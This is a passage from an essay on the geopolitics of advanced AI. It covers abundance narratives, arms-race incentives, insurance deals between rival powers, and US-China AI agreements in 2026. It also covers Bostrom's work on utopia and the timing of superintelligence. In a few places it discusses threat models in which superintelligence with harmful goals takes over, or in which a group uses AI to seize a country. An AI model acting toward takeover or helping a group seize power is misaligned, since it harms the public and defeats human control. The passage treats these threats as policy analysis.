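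Marshall's invitation was also open to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to the first talks in Paris and walked out within a week. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation, then withdrew after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow. Stalin saw joint planning and open accounts as a threat to his control of Eastern Europe, and some American officials had expected him to refuse. The same offer brought former enemies in the West closer and worsened relations with the main rival. In the race model's terms, the offer lowered enmity only where countries did not fear its conditions. The plan also involved real money, and the picture of European prosperity was not enough to persuade Congress to spend it, so Truman had to use the fear of communism as well.

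Atoms for Peace, which Eisenhower proposed at the UN in 1953, is closer to the AI case because it concerned a dangerous technology with great promised benefits. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. It also shaped the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, although American and Soviet protection of their allies probably explains much of this.

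Sharing nuclear technology did little to slow the countries that were in the arms race. While Eisenhower was president, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000. Sharing also spread the means to make bombs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and for which the United States had supplied heavy water.

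If AI follows the same pattern, an offer of shared benefits might persuade countries that are well behind to stay out of the race but change little between the United States and China. Amodei proposes something like this in his essay on the benefits of AI and compares it to Atoms for Peace. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support the coalition. The offer might reduce hostility among those countries, but the plan requires the democracies to win the race first, and China would have good reason to see their military superiority as a threat.

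### What people make of good futures

Pictures of a good future can make people want it more but expect it less. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test with 1,654 participants, some of whom read AI-written messages about climate change from an adult or a child living in the future. Compared with people who read no letter, readers felt more positive about the future in which governments act, but rated it as less likely, by 0.42 points after the adult's letter and 0.30 after the child's. People who felt more positive about that future, or thought it more likely, tended to support climate policy more, so the letters seem to have pushed support in opposite directions. The study covered only climate change and measured opinions, not behaviour. Still, the result matters for Drexler, because rivals who find abundance attractive but unlikely would have no reason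 to stop racing.

Polls on AI mostly show that people can like its benefits without trusting the overall result. In a HarrisX poll of more than 2,000 American voters, commissioned by an offshoot of a pro-technology political fund, 56% had a favourable view of AI's benefits and 61% thought it could help cure disease (Idaho Business Review, *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns*, 2026). When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, only 17% expected it to be positive and 42% negative. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The sponsors' interests may have influenced the questions in opposite directions, but Annenberg has no obvious stake, and its figures still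 suggest little confidence in the overall result.

Many people also doubt that the benefits will reach everyone. In a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Pew Research Center, 2026). None of these polls shows whether a more hopeful picture would change what voters demand, let alone what governments do.

There is better evidence that a picture of the future can make rivals more hostile. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of an AI race with China has distorted debates in both countries and damaged cooperation between them. It quotes the policy analyst Samm Sacks, who calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. In July 2025 the United States named its national AI plan "Winning the Race", while China, as the Australian Institute of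 International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox* notes, often uses the language of international cooperation, partly out of conviction and partly as diplomacy. A story about a race is easier to act on than one about abundance, because a single official can use it to win a budget, while abundance requires the other side to cooperate.

### Plenty as a reason to hurry

A picture of abundance can also make racing more attractive. Suppose a race between the two powers has even odds, and also a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves each with a hundredth of what it has now, a satisfaction of −2. If AI could only double the world's resources, the race would give each power an average satisfaction of −0.21, and both would do better to leave the technology alone. If AI could raise the total to 2,000, the average would be 0.92. Persuading both sides that the prize is large, without persuading them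 that they will share it, gives them a reason to accept a danger they would otherwise have refused.

Companies can reason in the same way. Arel (2025) notes in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that the heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly described utopian futures, and suggests that each company may believe it can secure the benefits for the public only by winning. Arel is mostly hopeful, since companies that care about the public might return to that aim once they have safe and powerful AI. But if four companies all believe this, all four will race, and their good intentions will not make the race any safer. Promised cures add to the pressure, because anyone who asks for a year's delay can be told how many patients will die during it. Whether the delay is worth those deaths depends on how much it reduces the chance of disaster, which a list of benefits doesn't show.

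The history of nuclear power is a reason to be wary of promises of abundance. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear electricity turned out to be useful but not especially cheap. Utilities built reactors for decades while the government put off deciding where to bury the used fuel, and the United States still has no permanent place for it.

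Promises of abundance can also make it easy to put off questions of distribution. If the total is 2,000, a power that gets 10% has a satisfaction of 2.3, not far below the 3.0 from an equal split, so arguing about shares can look petty. But the other power would have nine times as much to spend on weapons, research and influence, and could use them to take back the 10%. Drexler asks only for "some reasonable division of gains" and leaves open who would decide what is reasonable. Workers who wait until machines have replaced them before asking for a share would be in a similarly weak position.

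Watney thinks a positive story may be politically necessary, because it could bring together a coalition large enough to pass lasting rules, but that it isn't enough to say that data centres will cure cancer. He wants reforms that visibly improve people's lives, such as faster clinical trials, and public money for useful applications that companies have little reason to build. His modest version of abundance has an advantage over Drexler's because voters can check within a few years whether it has arrived, and a government that has already delivered some of the benefits at home will find it easier to convince a rival that it means to share the rest.

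## Should some commitments be made before the outcome is known?

Rivals who expect AI to bring plenty for everyone still have to decide when to promise each other a share. Some promises are only worth making while nobody knows who will win, and a race to build AGI could reveal the winner within a few years. If rivals follow the usual advice to wait for the facts before settling large questions, they may wait too long to make these promises.

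### The value of waiting

*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop a wild place that nobody could restore. They showed that if a planner will learn more later, the lost flexibility counts against developing now, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

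Suppose clearing a forest earns 100 today. Leaving it standing is worth 160 if its plants yield new medicines and 20 if they don't. With even odds, that is 90 on average, so a government that had to decide permanently today would clear it. Now suppose scientists will know the answer in ten years, and clearing the forest then would still earn 90. Half the time the government would keep a forest worth 160, and half the time it would clear the forest and earn 90. Waiting is therefore worth 125 on average, 25 more than clearing the forest today.

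If there is more than a 20% chance that illegal loggers will strip the forest within the ten years, the government does better to clear it now than to wait. A country that postpones a decision about AI faces the same problem if a rival might make the decision for it.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI law. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that learning to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. This means requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts, testing models, and helping companies guard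 their secrets. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable because the stakes are so high.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its best system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency revise such definitions, and would write some rules to apply only after a specified event.

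Keeping options open therefore takes a good deal of early commitment. A government that hires no experts can still pass a law in five years, but it will probably be a bad one. Critics worry that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their proposals only gather information, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Two readers of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) raised harder problems. One said the difficult part is deciding when to use the option. The other pointed out that, after a Supreme Court ruling in June, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff.

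The strategy works best between a government and the companies under its laws, because the government can still regulate them later. But a country that has lost a race to its rival may have no decisions left to make.

### Rules with an end date

Countries that have to agree on something now can still limit how long the agreement lasts. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed. He thinks this is most important for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, who may use resources in space, and how to govern a project to build AGI. A law could expire after computers had done a certain amount of work instead of after a number of years, so that it would come up for renewal sooner if AI made the world change faster.

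Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later found that 19 years is also the life expectancy of national constitutions. MacAskill's more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

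### Insurance before anyone has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that this advice leaves out a drawback of waiting. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Two great powers could likewise insure each other against losing the AI race, as long as neither knows which will lose.

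Take the two powers from the previous section, each with 1 unit now and 2,000 units at stake, whose satisfaction rises by 1 with every tenfold gain. At even odds, a race gives each an average satisfaction of 1.65. A guaranteed 45 units would be just as good, so each power should accept any share above about 2% instead of racing. As one side becomes more likely to win, it demands more:

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share its rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
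|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 15% | 0.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 47% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.07% | 32% |
| 99% | 93% | 0.05% | 7% |

Waiting reduces the room for a deal on average, even though the odds might become more equal. Suppose one power has a 75% chance of winning today, and by next year its chance will be either 50% or 100%, each equally likely. The powers have 85% of the total to bargain over now. Next year they will have either 95.5% or nothing, an average of about 48%. Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer to deal early, since the weaker side can offer the stronger side a bigger share to make up for the leverage the stronger side would have gained by waiting.

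This assumes that both powers expect one of them to end up dominant and, as before, that each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the last. They don't have to agree on the odds. If each is 90% sure that it will win, each demands only 47%, so they can still reach a deal. At 92%, each would demand 54%, and they couldn't.

Waiting may also be less bad than it looks in the table, because even a small share is worth a lot to a power that would otherwise have nothing. If the powers waited until one of them had a 99% chance and then split the remaining 7% evenly, their average expected satisfaction beforehand would be 2.58, compared with 3.0 from an equal split today. They would lose much more by waiting if the leader took the whole 7%, since the average would then be 1.67, hardly better than racing.

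### Bets on the size of the prize and on moral truth

Uncertainty about how much there will be to share can also make a deal worthwhile. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if society becomes rich and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds of either. Annie cares only about her average outcome, while Bob fears ending up poor. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if society becomes rich, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob valued his original prospects as much as a guaranteed 32 units, and he values his new ones as much as a guaranteed 35.

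Courts might not enforce this deal. If governments auctioned off the stars, as the United States auctions radio frequencies, people could stake money they already had. But if a government gave every citizen a share, most wealth might arrive as a windfall, and people would have to pledge income from a distribution nobody had yet promised. Common-law courts generally don't recognise such pledges.

The last kind of uncertainty is about what is right. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a moral theory is true on which resources can do 100 times as much good. She and Ben each expect to have 50 units whether or not it is true. Ben doesn't care about the theory, so he promises Ava all 50 of his units if it turns out to be true, in return for 6 of hers if it turns out to be false. His average rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040.

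Somebody then has to decide whether the theory is true. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben agree in advance on a future AI model, tests of its fairness, and the wording of the question, with the deal cancelled if the model reaches no verdict. It argues that such bets should be allowed because resources would flow to people who act on the correct moral view. That follows only if the model is good at finding moral truth rather than repeating its developers' beliefs. Nobody knows how to check this, whereas people who bet on a mathematical conjecture can check the proof.

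### Protecting people from their own bargains

People might sign away enormous wealth before they understood its value. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Such a mistake would be harder to recover from if people could no longer earn a living by working.

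Forethought considers several safeguards. People could have to show that they understand a deal before signing it. Judges, perhaps with AI advisers, could cancel deals that were clearly foolish given what people knew at the time, but not deals that merely turned out badly. Governments could ban harmful uses of whatever people won. The most robust idea is to cap how much anyone may stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, because nobody could then lose more than a tenth of that claim, even if the tests and judges were poor.

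The two powers could also guarantee each other a minimum and leave the rest undecided. If each were sure of 10% of the 2,000 units and they raced for the other 80%, their average satisfaction would be 2.78, more than four-fifths of the way from racing for everything to an equal split. A guarantee of just 1% would get them about halfway. A small commitment could therefore provide most of the insurance, although the race for the rest might still be dangerous.

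### Would the winner keep its promise?

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made earlier. This is the most serious problem for early agreements. A homeowner can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, but no court could make a country that dominates the world hand over half of its gains. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to it.

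A small guarantee would be less tempting to break than an equal split. After winning, a power that broke an equal split would raise its satisfaction by 0.30, compared with only 0.05 for breaking a 10% guarantee. But it would still gain something by breaking the small guarantee, and nobody could punish it.

Forethought hopes that AI could provide the missing enforcement. The powers could agree to grow in step and retaliate early against small violations. American and Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons worked somewhat like this, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. One of them limited missile defences so that neither side could safely attack. But a lead in AI might be easier to build in secret than missiles, and a single violation might be enough to win.

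Each power could instead build military machines that obey the agreement rather than national leaders, as in the permanent treaties MacAskill imagines. Or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to stop either of them. Each would need to be sure the other had not hidden a loophole in the system, and the methods of checking might have loopholes too. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and it notes that leaders might find the methods too strange to trust.

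If these methods did work, they could make bad terms as permanent as an AGI-enforced constitution would. The terms would also depend on who negotiated them. Two presidents could divide the future between themselves and leave out their own citizens, who would then have no way to reopen the deal.

An expiry date reduces this danger but weakens the insurance. Suppose two powers agree to share equally for ten years, and by the end one of them would have a 99% chance of winning a race. That power will then demand a 93% share in the next agreement. If both expect this, they may spend the ten years competing for the stronger position. A permanent guarantee of a small share, with temporary rules about everything else, seems a reasonable compromise. It would leave later generations free to change most things, but someone would still have to enforce the guarantee.

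### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No international agreement on AI that the United States made in the autumn of 2026 comes close to this. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of *super intelligence*, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The Chinese statement, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses the term AI. Both countries promised another exchange by the end of November.

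The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the summit counted as the promised exchange. Both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips.

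On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Xi's reported words were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said AI should always remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't said which military actions it covers.

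Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reported that the accord covers the companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

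None of these arrangements is legally binding. The dialogue commits the two countries only to talk, and either could stop without penalty. Some state laws do bind companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock would welcome such laws and the incident channel, because both give governments information without deciding much in advance.

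The promises made in 2026 may still be useful. A channel for reporting accidents helps both countries whichever is ahead, so neither has an obvious reason to abandon it after winning. It also does not restrict their competition. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent as saying that America is ahead and must stay ahead.

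Insurance is worth most if the winner takes everything, as Trump says, but his confidence in winning makes an equal split unlikely. An American government that put its chance of winning at 95% and valued resources as the two imaginary powers do would want at least 68% of the total. That would leave up to 32% for China, which on the same assumptions would be better off accepting even 1% than racing. But neither the dialogue nor the military understanding divides any future gains.

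## Which strategic questions does a picture of the end state leave out?

Negotiators who want to divide the gains from AI have to settle who signs, when the deal starts and what each side gives up in the meantime. Someone who describes the world after the deal can skip these questions. That is often sensible, but somebody else then has to answer them.

### Two accounts of the destination

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning once AI does everything better than people can. In his summary of the book, he makes this conditional on whether "this transition to the machine intelligence era goes well". In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said the book "just brackets" the difficulties on the way, such as getting AI to do what people want and preventing its use for war or oppression. He still thinks "most of our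 time should be focused on making sure we actually get there".

This is a fair choice for a book about meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow", with fairer government and better hospitals but still scarcity and illness. If Bostrom had kept scarcity and illness in, readers could have blamed them for any emptiness they saw in utopian life. Similarly, a researcher who wanted to find out whether retirement itself makes people unhappy would look at retirees who are healthy and have enough money. Bostrom has written about the politics elsewhere, for example in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016).

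In July 2025, researchers met for a workshop on *post-AGI civilizational equilibria*, meaning states that a society with AGI could settle into and stay in. According to the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they would consider "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". This is a reasonable first question, because there is no point in planning a route to a state that can't last.

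In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, co-organiser David Duvenaud reported that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests still counted after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This plan depends on who owns what when AGI arrives and who controls the AI that gives the answers. A study of stable states can leave out both.

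Two of the talks show the difference between an outcome that lasts and one that people can reach. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two countries, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. But there may also be one in which both governments neglect their citizens, because if only one government spent money on them, it would fall behind. If so, we can't tell from Patell's result whether two countries already in an arms race would end up in the good equilibrium or the bad one.

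The organisers knew this, and they also wanted to discuss whether civilisation could settle into several very different states and what evidence would tell us where we are heading. The notice for the third workshop, in May 2026, added what people should do now to prepare. But the gap remains large. Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a notice for another 2026 workshop, describes the path from AI's abilities to good results as some of the "least explored work".

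### Who is in charge, who pays and who can object

Political terms usually last several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that whoever holds these positions when superintelligence arrives will therefore probably keep them through the period of fastest change. The current American president's term ends in January 2029. If superintelligence arrived in the spring of 2028, he would decide how the government used it, and if it arrived a year later, a successor would. A one-year delay could therefore change a great deal even if researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime, but the picture of the solved world would be the same in both cases.

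Describing the end state also doesn't settle which losses on the way are acceptable. Bostrom (2026) takes up this question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. He compares launching superintelligence to having risky heart surgery, and notes that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

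Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. They usually recommend waiting no more than a few years. But the same delay affects people differently. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a launch in ten years has a 10% chance, and survivors live another 1,400 years on average. For a child who is almost sure to live another ten years, launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years on average, and waiting gives 10 + 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,270. A patient with five years to live also gets 1,120 years on average from a launch now, but only five if everyone waits. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

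These sums count only people already alive. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the journalist Steven Levy's objection that after extinction no more people are born. Bostrom answered that he was asking what would be best for the existing population. He has left the interests of future generations to later work, and says he wouldn't argue that his stance is the correct one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the position abhorrent. Someone who counts future people could want the same solved world as Bostrom, but would care far more about halving the risk of extinction than about the length of the delay.

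The people who could object to all this may lose the means to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI researchers, who could form a union today and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. That threat would mean little once AI could do their jobs. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should control the government, but the people who stand to gain that control will have more reason to resist any limit on it as it becomes clearer who they are.

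### Which technology should come first

The order of inventions can matter more than their speed. Drago defends Bostrom's idea of differential technology development, which aims for technologies that protect people to arrive before those that endanger them.

Suppose that AI able to persuade most people of almost anything arrives in 2028, that reliable AI fact-checkers arrive in 2031, and that each year in between brings a 5% chance that propaganda does lasting damage to democracy. The total chance of damage is then about 14%, and delaying both technologies by ten years doesn't change it. Slowing all research to half speed widens the gap to six years and raises the chance to about 26%, although people would also have longer to respond. Bringing the fact-checkers forward by two years cuts the chance to 5%.

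By default, AI that persuades people may well arrive before AI that checks facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that organisations spend perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so better persuasion already has buyers. Fact-checkers have fewer buyers and need time to earn people's trust. They don't think this order is inevitable, since AI companies choose which projects to fund. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

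The experiment also shows the main difficulty, which is that talking someone out of a false belief is itself persuasion. A model that does it well could probably also talk people into false beliefs, so researchers can't simply develop the defensive ability first. Von Neumann had the same worry about technology in general. People can probably still change the order in which persuasion products reach the public and win its trust. Even that could go wrong, because people who learn to distrust every argument from a machine will ignore the good ones too.

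The idea works better when attack and defence use different knowledge. In the interview about his book, Bostrom suggested that the invention most likely to destroy civilisation before superintelligence arrives might be an AI tool for designing biological weapons. Monitoring sewage for new viruses or improving the air filters in public buildings does not require knowing how to design a biological weapon. Governments could pay for both now, and AI companies could keep the most dangerous virology out of their models' training data. But if any company released a capable model without such precautions, the weapon-design tool might still arrive before the defences.

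Bostrom also pointed out that superintelligence could protect people from many other dangers if it went well. Someone who mainly fears engineered viruses could therefore want superintelligence sooner, while someone who mainly fears superintelligence would want it last. Differential technology development can't settle that disagreement, because it is a method for choosing the order in which dangers arrive, and they disagree about which danger is greater.

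### Which decisions can wait for better advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the best argument for leaving most decisions until later. If superintelligence has harmful goals, it will take over and our other preparations won't matter. If it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than we could. On this view, the only problem worth working on now is how to give AI the right goals.

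They partly agree. Searching for new drugs by hand achieves little if AI will soon search much faster. Nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, so most of the work on them can wait, though a few experts should start now. But they give several reasons why other decisions can't wait.

Some problems will arrive before AI is able to solve them. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and the more capable systems that came later would then work for that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI could take over more easily with help from people who already have some power.

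Other opportunities will close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may influence how large a drone army each country builds later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one had hardly changed in nearly 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much. Rivals can insure each other against losing the race only before one of them has won.

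| Decision | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which new drugs to look for | Mostly | AI will search much faster |
| How to control nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late |
| Who may settle other stars | Yes, if nobody leaves first | Countries could agree to postpone departures |
| How armies may use autonomous weapons | No | Early norms may shape later arsenals |
| Who leads governments and AI companies | No | Replacing leaders takes months or years |
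| How rivals would share the gains | No | The winner would have no reason to agree |

Governments could temporarily ban sending probes beyond the solar system, which would keep the question of who owns the stars open until people had superintelligent advice about it. This would require an early agreement, but a much simpler one than a plan for dividing up the galaxy.

Good advice also helps only if leaders use it. Suppose a committee would choose the right rule half the time today and 90% of the time with superintelligent advice, but the result is always bad if the opportunity to act closes while it waits. Waiting is better if the chance of the opportunity closing is below 44%. If the committee would ignore the advice half the time, it would choose the right rule only 70% of the time after waiting, and the threshold falls to 29%. So anything that makes leaders more likely to take good advice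 increases the number of decisions that can safely wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training officials to use AI now and relaxing the rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models. They also want companies to build advisers that challenge politicians instead of flattering them.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would make life meaningful in a solved world. This looks like one of the easiest questions about the transition to postpone, because people in that world would have plenty of time and excellent help in answering it. He writes about it now because somebody, perhaps a group at an AI company or in a government, may have to decide what sort of future to aim for, and he doesn't want them to rely on the first thing that comes to mind. He hopes the book will put them in a generous and open-minded mood. His reason is good if the decision comes early and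 in a hurry, but much weaker if people reach the solved world with their options still open.

### Same destination, different steps

People who share a picture of the end state can still disagree about what to do next. According to Bostrom, his opponents Yudkowsky and Soares seem, like him, to favour building superintelligence eventually, though after a very long delay and with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Yet they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI now, while in his models the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. They also disagree with him about the order of technologies, since they want to improve people before building superintelligence.

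Much of their disagreement comes from different estimates of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. In Bostrom's own simple model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the chance is 99%, launching it is the worse choice because it reduces that average to 14 years, but if the chance is 50%, launching raises it to 700. A picture of the end state doesn't help to choose between these estimates. Both sides still have a reason to want governments that could run a pause well, because Bostrom warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

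People who want different futures can also agree on the next step. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom about the book, observed that people agree much more about what they don't want, such as illness and poverty, than about what they do want. Forethought makes a similar point with the analogy of travellers lost in the wilderness, who can agree to climb to higher ground before they know where they are going.

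Suppose one person wants to fill the galaxies with happy minds and another wants humanity to stay on Earth and leave space alone. Both could support the ban on probes. The first might think that a free-for-all would waste 60% of the value of space, and would then support the ban only if its chance of becoming permanent was below 60%. The second would hope that it became permanent. They could both vote for the ban but would disagree about when it should end, and they could have predicted that disagreement if each had described the future they wanted.
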